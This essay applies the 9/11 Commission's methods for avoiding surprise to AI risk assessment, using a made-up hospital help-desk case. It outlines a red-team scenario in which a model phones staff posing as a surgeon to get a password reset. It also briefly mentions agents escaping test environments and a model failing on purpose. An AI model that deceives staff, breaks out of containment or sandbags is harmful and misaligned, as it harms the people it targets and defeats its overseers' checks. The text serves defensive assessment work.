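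The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not take the first three steps for attacks by aircraft. The Commission thinks that if the Center had looked at the problem from al-Qaeda's side, it would soon have noticed that al-Qaeda needed someone willing to die who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious indicator, and agencies could have asked for reports of it. The FBI memo about Arizona flight schools came in July 2001, and in August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The CIA's leaders received a briefing on him headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warning because nobody had decided beforehand that extremists learning to fly mattered. For the fourth step, a serious look at the defences might have led to stronger cockpit doors and new instructions for crews.

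This account is convincing partly because the Commission already knew what had happened. An office that followed the four steps in 1999 would also have written indicators for truck bombs, boats, nerve gas and stolen radioactive material, leaving less attention for flight lessons. Most people who take flying lessons are harmless, so the indicator is useful only when combined with other evidence, such as a known link to al-Qaeda.

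The Commission concludes that the methods for avoiding surprise "did not fail" but "were not really tried", so 9/11 is not evidence that they would have worked. In one important exception, the Commission found, analysts had regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Al-Qaeda did not later attack the United States with any of these, but that may have been due more to its limited abilities than to the analysts' work.

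### The four steps applied to the hospital

The assessors who worry about a hospital's network already do something similar when they design tests around a threat model.

| The Commission's step | What the assessors do | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine how an enemy might attack | Write a threat model | They must imagine many kinds of user, with no single enemy to study |
| Identify indicators | Decide which test results would be worrying | A test result is evidence of an ability, and a flight lesson is a sign of a plan |
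| Collect intelligence on them | Run the tests, then watch how people use the model | They can produce much of the evidence themselves |
| Adopt defences | Add safeguards or restrict access | The developer doesn't control the hospital's defences |

The first step transfers well, especially the search for whatever the attacker finds hardest to get. If the three criminals already have everything except a way to take over an administrator's account, the assessors should test whether the model can do that.

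The same habit helps with broad claims about AI. At a House hearing in July 2026, Congressman Josh Gottheimer said that 9/11 had taken years of planning, training camps and dozens of people, and that "AI is collapsing all of that" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings*, 2026). This combines at least three claims, and one could be true without the others. A model might save plotters months of planning, but it would have done much less to help al-Qaeda find pilots willing to die. Assessors could measure the planning time saved by asking two groups of volunteers to organise the same harmless but complicated operation, with only one group using the model.

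AI assessors have an advantage over the Counterterrorist Center in the second and third steps. The Center could only wait for a suspicious person to enrol at a flight school, while assessors can immediately give the model the administrator's account to attack. Once the model is in use, they still need indicators in the older sense, because a test won't reveal which customers are criminals.

The fourth step is harder for a developer than it was for the government. The FAA could require stronger doors on every American airliner. A developer can change its own model, but it can't make a hospital change how its help desk resets passwords.

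Some defences, though, need little imagination. In 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore. It consulted experts inside and outside the government. Its report never mentioned suicide hijackings, but it did criticise the lax screening of passengers and what they carried onto planes. Better screening might have made the 2001 hijackings harder, whatever the hijackers meant to do with the aircraft. Likewise, a hospital that requires two people to approve every password reset is better protected against kinds of callers nobody has thought of, whether human or AI.

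### Two readings of 9/11

Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden administration's White House special adviser for AI (Defense One, 2026), told the House Intelligence Committee that AI presents "in its own way, a similar kind of challenge" to the one the government failed to meet before 9/11. At that time, he said, the government could not take seriously a threat that didn't fit its existing categories, and it could not connect information scattered across institutions. He thinks both problems are recurring, because AI is advancing faster than institutions are adapting and private companies hold the most important data.

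The House Intelligence Committee quoted him with approval in its review of 31 August 2026. When it met to approve the review, its chairman, Rick Crawford, warned in a published statement that "the next 9/11 might not look like 9/11". One of the committee's 20 recommendations concerns "Black Swan" risks from AI, meaning events with enormous effects that almost nobody expected. It then describes the risk that advanced models could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. That would be terrible, but it isn't a black swan, because the committee itself says that keeping such weapons from terrorists has been a major concern since 9/11, and AI developers already test for this risk.

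The recommendation is also vague about what anyone should do. The committee asks intelligence agencies and policymakers to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from rogue actors, and asks the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report* mocks the concern about slow adoption as a threat from "insufficient gusto". The committee doesn't say how an agency should choose when the two goals conflict.

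Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that the attacks followed from "over active imaginations", contrary to the usual lesson. In his view, officials in the 1990s imagined every conceivable technological threat, couldn't decide which to focus on, and paid too little attention to the terrorists they actually faced. The threats they focused on most included cyber and biological attacks, which people now expect from AI.

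Lawson worked on these threats as a student. In 1999 he wrote reports for a database of chemical and biological terrorism, covering most of the incidents involving Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to use anthrax but failed, because turning a biological agent into a weapon is very difficult. In 2001 he wrote a seminar paper on the "Cyber-Intifada" between Israelis and Palestinians, and found that it fell short of its description as the first war in cyberspace. The writer Winn Schwartau had warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" ten years earlier.

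### Testing both against the record

The Commission's report supports Lawson more than its most famous phrase suggests. Exotic weapons were the one area where analysts regularly used the proper warning methods. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat reports. He had worried about aircraft since at least the 1996 Olympics, and he attributed that worry more to Tom Clancy's novels than to the intelligence agencies. An official in Clarke's position could have had ten more such ideas and been no better at picking out the right one.

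But there is also evidence against Lawson. The Counterterrorist Center's head of analysis until 1999 played down the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. A few months before 9/11, he wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism as dealing with "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism. He was at least as sceptical of grand threats as Lawson would have liked, and his view did not help to foresee 9/11.

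Lawson's argument also holds only if the exotic threats drew attention away from al-Qaeda's ordinary methods. The record suggests that nobody was paying much attention to terrorism at all. The Center had 30 to 40 analysts, who spent most of their time on questions about collection. The last national estimate on terrorism before the attacks came out in 1997 and mentioned bin Laden in three sentences. In the summer of 2001, a new branch for strategic assessment got permission to hire about ten people, and its chief started work on 10 September. The Commission gives nine titles of briefing articles on bin Laden as examples, and only one is about biological or radiological weapons.

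The record also fits Buchanan's argument poorly. The government had separate categories for hijacking and suicide bombing, and several officials had combined the two, but officials failed to imagine the scale of an attack. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 9/11. A week before the attacks, when Clarke asked the national security adviser to picture the day after a strike, he wrote of "hundreds" of dead. The record supports Buchanan better on scattered information, which the Commission treats mainly as a management problem. The National Security Agency, for example, could quickly have identified one of the future hijackers from its own database, but it waited for another agency to ask.

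The main shortage before 9/11 was of people whose job was to test scenarios and act on the results. The Commission says nearly this when it describes the challenge as fleshing out and testing the scenarios, then turning them into action. Neither Lawson's remedy of ignoring exotic scenarios nor asking officials to be more imaginative would have supplied those people.

His scepticism may also be out of date. A week after 9/11, someone began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually blamed a government scientist, which fits Lawson's point that such weapons require unusual skill, but the threat was real. Cyberattacks have become routine since his seminar paper, and the House Intelligence Committee lists a Russian operation that went undetected for a year. A warning that was premature in 1999 can be reasonable in 2026. Whether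 AI has made biological attacks easier depends on how much it helps people who lack that skill, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is much better evidence of this than either side's reading of 9/11.

### Writing scenarios

The simplest remedy is to have people write down what could go wrong. In 2020, after a leading AI conference began asking researchers to describe the possible harms of their work, Margarita Boyarskaya, Alexandra Olteanu and Kate Crawford wrote *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. They thought researchers drew on too narrow a set of familiar harms and should consider more of the people a system affects, including those who never use it. In the hospital example, these people would include the patients and whoever answers the phone at the help desk.

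Scenarios widen the range of possibilities people consider, but they distort people's sense of how likely those possibilities are. In two experiments, students estimated the chance of a terrorist attack. They also estimated the chance of an attack by al-Qaeda and, separately, of an attack by people unconnected with it. These last two estimates added up to 2.4 times the first, although they covered the same events. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

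A team that divides "misuse by criminals" into 15 vivid stories may end up much more worried than a team that considers it as one item. This isn't always bad, since officials before 9/11 would have done better to worry more. But the extra worry comes from how the team divided the question, so it doesn't show how large the danger is.

A related problem is that detail makes a scenario easier to picture, so it feels more believable, but cannot make it more likely. "The model phones the help desk" must be at least as likely as "the model phones the help desk on a Friday night, posing as a surgeon who is late for an operation". The longer version is much easier to turn into a test, though, because it specifies whom to impersonate and when to call. Scenario writers should probably include the details and let someone else estimate the probabilities.

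### Devil's advocates and red teams

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not she disagrees with it. Israeli military intelligence set up an office for this after the surprise of 1973, but Hamas still surprised it in 2023. One case proves little, but experiments also suggest that the method is weak. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared groups that included a genuine dissenter with groups that included someone playing devil's advocate. The genuine dissenter prompted more original thinking. People seem to discount an argument when they know someone was assigned to make it.

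Whether a devil's advocate believes her own argument matters less for AI if she can ask for a test. Suppose she claims that a model could talk a hospital's help desk into resetting a password. Her colleagues may suspect that she doesn't believe it, but if the model gets the password in the test, they no longer need to rely on her sincerity.

A red team takes the attacker's side. In intelligence work this is usually an exercise on paper. In 1998 Clarke ran one in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise was excellent as an act of imagination. It identified a real gap three years before the September 11 attacks, but it ended without a clear resolution.

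An AI red team can attack the system itself, so it can produce evidence as well as a story. Some AI exercises still produce only a story, as Clarke's did. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a RAND exercise in which researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to the plans. The paper asks whether the same teams might later have arrived at a deadlier weapon or found other ways for the model to help. When a red team finds no danger, that gives only limited reassurance, as with any other test, and these teams were also judged only on their plans.

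Clarke's exercise suggests an easy improvement that would work for either field. Before a red team starts, someone with a budget should agree to take responsibility for responding to whatever it finds.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known techniques for making intelligence analysts more careful. It is meant to stop an analyst from collecting support for the explanation she already favours. She draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2. She adds up only the negative scores for each explanation and chooses the one with the fewest points against it.

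ACH's scoring rule can give strange results because it counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. Suppose the president's analysts have five pieces of evidence about the army at the border. Four fit an invasion very well and one fits it badly, so invasion scores −2. Four of the same pieces have little bearing on a bluff and the fifth counts slightly against it, so bluff scores −1. ACH ranks the bluff as more likely because it leaves out the four pieces that strongly favour invasion, which Bayes' rule would count.

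In 2004, after 9/11 and the mistakes about Iraq's weapons, Congress required US agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. But Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that there is little evidence of how analysts apply the techniques or whether they work.

One experiment randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups of 25. One group had just been trained in ACH and had to use it, while the other was trained afterwards and could approach the problem in any way. Everyone read about a man from a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned 12 facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. They then estimated the chance that he belonged to each tribe. Assuming the traits were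 independent within each tribe, the correct answers under Bayes' rule were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between how useful analysts rated each fact and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random guessing would have produced an average error of 33 points. ACH users were slightly less accurate than the others, although the difference could easily be due to chance. They were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but this didn't make their answers more accurate.

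Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH did. The researchers replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100%, so that 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, so not all of the improvement came from the wisdom of the group. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a better order, which averaging random answers did not.

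The analysts were young, with 14 months' experience on average, and the experiment gave them exact percentages, which real intelligence problems don't. More importantly here, it also supplied all four explanations, so it couldn't test whether ACH, which starts with listing the possibilities, helps people think of one they would otherwise have missed. The experiment is good evidence against relying on ACH to weigh explanations, but it provides almost no evidence about failures of imagination.

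AI assessors could use the grid to explain an odd result, such as a model that stalls at the administrator's account. They might list a poor harness, a refusal, bad luck, a real lack of ability and deliberate failure as possible causes. They would then learn more by changing the harness and rerunning the test than by adding up scores.

### Checking assumptions

In an assumption check, analysts write down the assumptions behind their conclusion, why they believe them, and what they would expect to see if those assumptions were false. The FAA's analysts did the first part in 1999, when they wrote that a suicide hijacking was unlikely because it offered no chance to negotiate for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison, and other captives. They assumed that al-Qaeda would hijack a plane to bargain.

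They could have checked this assumption against al-Qaeda's behaviour. It bombed two American embassies with trucks in 1998 and attacked the USS *Cole* with a boat in October 2000, and neither time did it try to bargain. By then the assumption was doubtful, but it supported a conclusion about hijacking, and the evidence against it was in files about truck and boat attacks.

American air defence planners imagined hijacked airliners as weapons, but assumed they would come from overseas, which would leave time to identify the target and send up fighters. All four planes on 9/11 took off from American airports. Like the Israeli belief in 1973 that Egypt would wait for bombers before attacking, this assumption led people to prepare for the wrong version of a danger they had considered.

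The House Intelligence Committee recommends that agencies study their successes as well as their failures, and ask how they would interpret the same reports from a different country. If an analyst would be alarmed by photographs of massed tanks in one country but is reassured by them in another, the difference comes mostly from the analyst's beliefs about the two countries. An AI developer could ask its assessors how they would interpret a disturbing test result if it came from a competitor's model.

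The case for assumption checks rests much more on stories like these than on experiments, and the stories are told with hindsight. The FAA assumptions that mattered are easy to pick out in 2026, but the agency's analysts in 1999 might have listed 30 assumptions and spent their time on ones that didn't matter.

For AI, though, people can often turn a written assumption into a test. Before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had assumed that its test environments would stay closed. Someone could have checked this by asking a few agents to try to get out.

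### From a scenario to a revised assumption

The assessors in the hospital case left phone calls out of their tests. When they write down why, they find they had assumed that help desk staff would notice the caller was a machine. One of them writes a scenario to challenge that assumption. On a Friday night, the model phones the help desk pretending to be a surgeon who can't open a patient's scans, has an operation in 20 minutes and needs a new password.

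The assessors set up a mock help desk staffed by volunteers who work on help desks. In 100 calls, a person reads the kind of script ordinary fraudsters use. In another 100, the model makes the call. In a final 100, the model calls, but the staff must ring back on the number in the hospital's directory before they reset anything. The assessors shuffle the order of the first 200 calls and afterwards ask the staff whether they suspected a machine.

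Suppose the results are:

| Caller | Passwords obtained in 100 calls |
|---|---|
| Person with a script | 6 |
| Model | 18 |
| Model, with the call-back rule | 1 |

Staff suspect a machine in only 25 of the model's first 100 calls, so the assumption was wrong. The model's advantage over the script is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so it is probably real but could be small. The call-back rule helps much more than having staff listen for a machine. Even so, one success in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of about 5%.

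The assessors revise their assumption and now think the model can fool the staff but can't easily get round a call-back rule. This suggests another scenario, in which the model first persuades the switchboard to change the surgeon's number in the directory. The developer had planned to filter requests about malicious code, but after this result it looks for customers who use the model to impersonate hospital staff.

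The true rate could be higher than 18%, because volunteers who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than tired staff on a real shift. It could also vary between hospitals, because some follow their own rules better than others. Still, the assessors have turned a scenario into a measured rate in perhaps a few weeks, whereas Clarke had a good scenario in 1998 but no way to find out how often such an attack would succeed.

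### Choosing what to test

A team of five could probably write 50 scenarios like the surgeon's in an afternoon, and an AI model could write 500. There are millions of possible combinations of users, goals, tools and settings. Testing is much slower, so AI assessment may be limited mainly by the time and money to test ideas and the judgement to pick the right ones.

A test is worth running only if its result might change what someone does. Suppose a developer will add a safeguard if a test shows that the model has some dangerous ability, and won't otherwise. If the test is reliable, its expected benefit is the chance that the model has the ability multiplied by the loss that the safeguard would prevent. These figures are invented:

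| Scenario | Chance the model can do it | Loss the safeguard would prevent | Expected benefit | Cost of the test | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call to a help desk | 30% | $20 million | $6 million | $30,000 | $200 |
| Takeover of a hospital's network | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | $100,000 | $100 |
| Helping a novice make a virus | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million | $5 million | $20 |

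With $150,000, the developer should run the two cheaper tests. Lawson's complaint is sensible on this point, because a developer that starts with the most frightening scenario may never test the phone-call scenario. With $6 million, it should run all three, because skipping the virus test on the grounds that it sounds like a thriller would give up most of the total benefit.

The ranking is sensitive to guesses, especially about rare disasters. If the probability in the last row is 0.01% instead of 1%, the test costs five times its expected benefit. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart just by thinking about them, which is a reason to look for a cheap partial test first, such as whether novices can complete the hardest step with the model's help.

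### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues at Harvard want to make such guesses less arbitrary by bringing in people who price disasters for a living. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. They call it the Lucretius problem when analysts infer future risks only from the last group.

The proposed remedy, dark speculation, has three stages. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, who decide what to charge for covering a risk, then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again. Each round identifies some previously unimagined events.

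The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. Insurers are told the bomb's size and the wind direction, and must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model:

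total loss by time *t* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at a steady average rate and their size doesn't depend on how many there are, the expected total loss is the rate × the average loss × the time. Suppose underwriters think an AI-assisted attack will shut down a city's hospitals once every 50 years on average and cost $400 million each time. The expected loss over ten years is 0.02 attacks per year × $400 million × 10 years = $80 million. An estimate based only on past events would be zero until the first attack.

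Carpenter and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this model to compare their process with learning from history alone. Under what they consider reasonable assumptions about costs, their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates. They also find value in studying several kinds of risk in parallel, writing "thick" scenarios that describe causes and possible countermeasures, and keeping the writers independent of the underwriters. This independence seems especially wise because a vivid story can greatly inflate a probability estimate. They expect the process to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because an underwriter can give an implausible story a very low probability.

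The weak point is where that probability comes from. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers suppose that the bomb has gone off and estimate what it would cost, which they can do because they know a great deal about buildings and wages. They know much less about how often an AI system will help someone attack a hospital, so an underwriter's figure for that would still be a guess. Pricing scenarios separately can also mislead if several depend on the same step. If ten attacks all require a stolen administrator's password, for example, their risks aren't independent, and better password rules might prevent most of them. Events that nobody has imagined still have no price, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their approach can't eliminate this kind of ambiguity.

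Tests could give underwriters some of the information they lack. An underwriter who had only the surgeon's story might put the chance of a successful call anywhere from 1% to 50%. After the mock help desk test, she could start from 18%, or from 1% for a hospital that always rings back. She would still have to estimate how many criminals will try. Carpenter and colleagues don't propose their process as a way to sell insurance, but it could also help get hospitals to adopt the call-back rule. The AI developer can't order a hospital to follow the rule, but an insurer can charge the hospital less if its help desk does.
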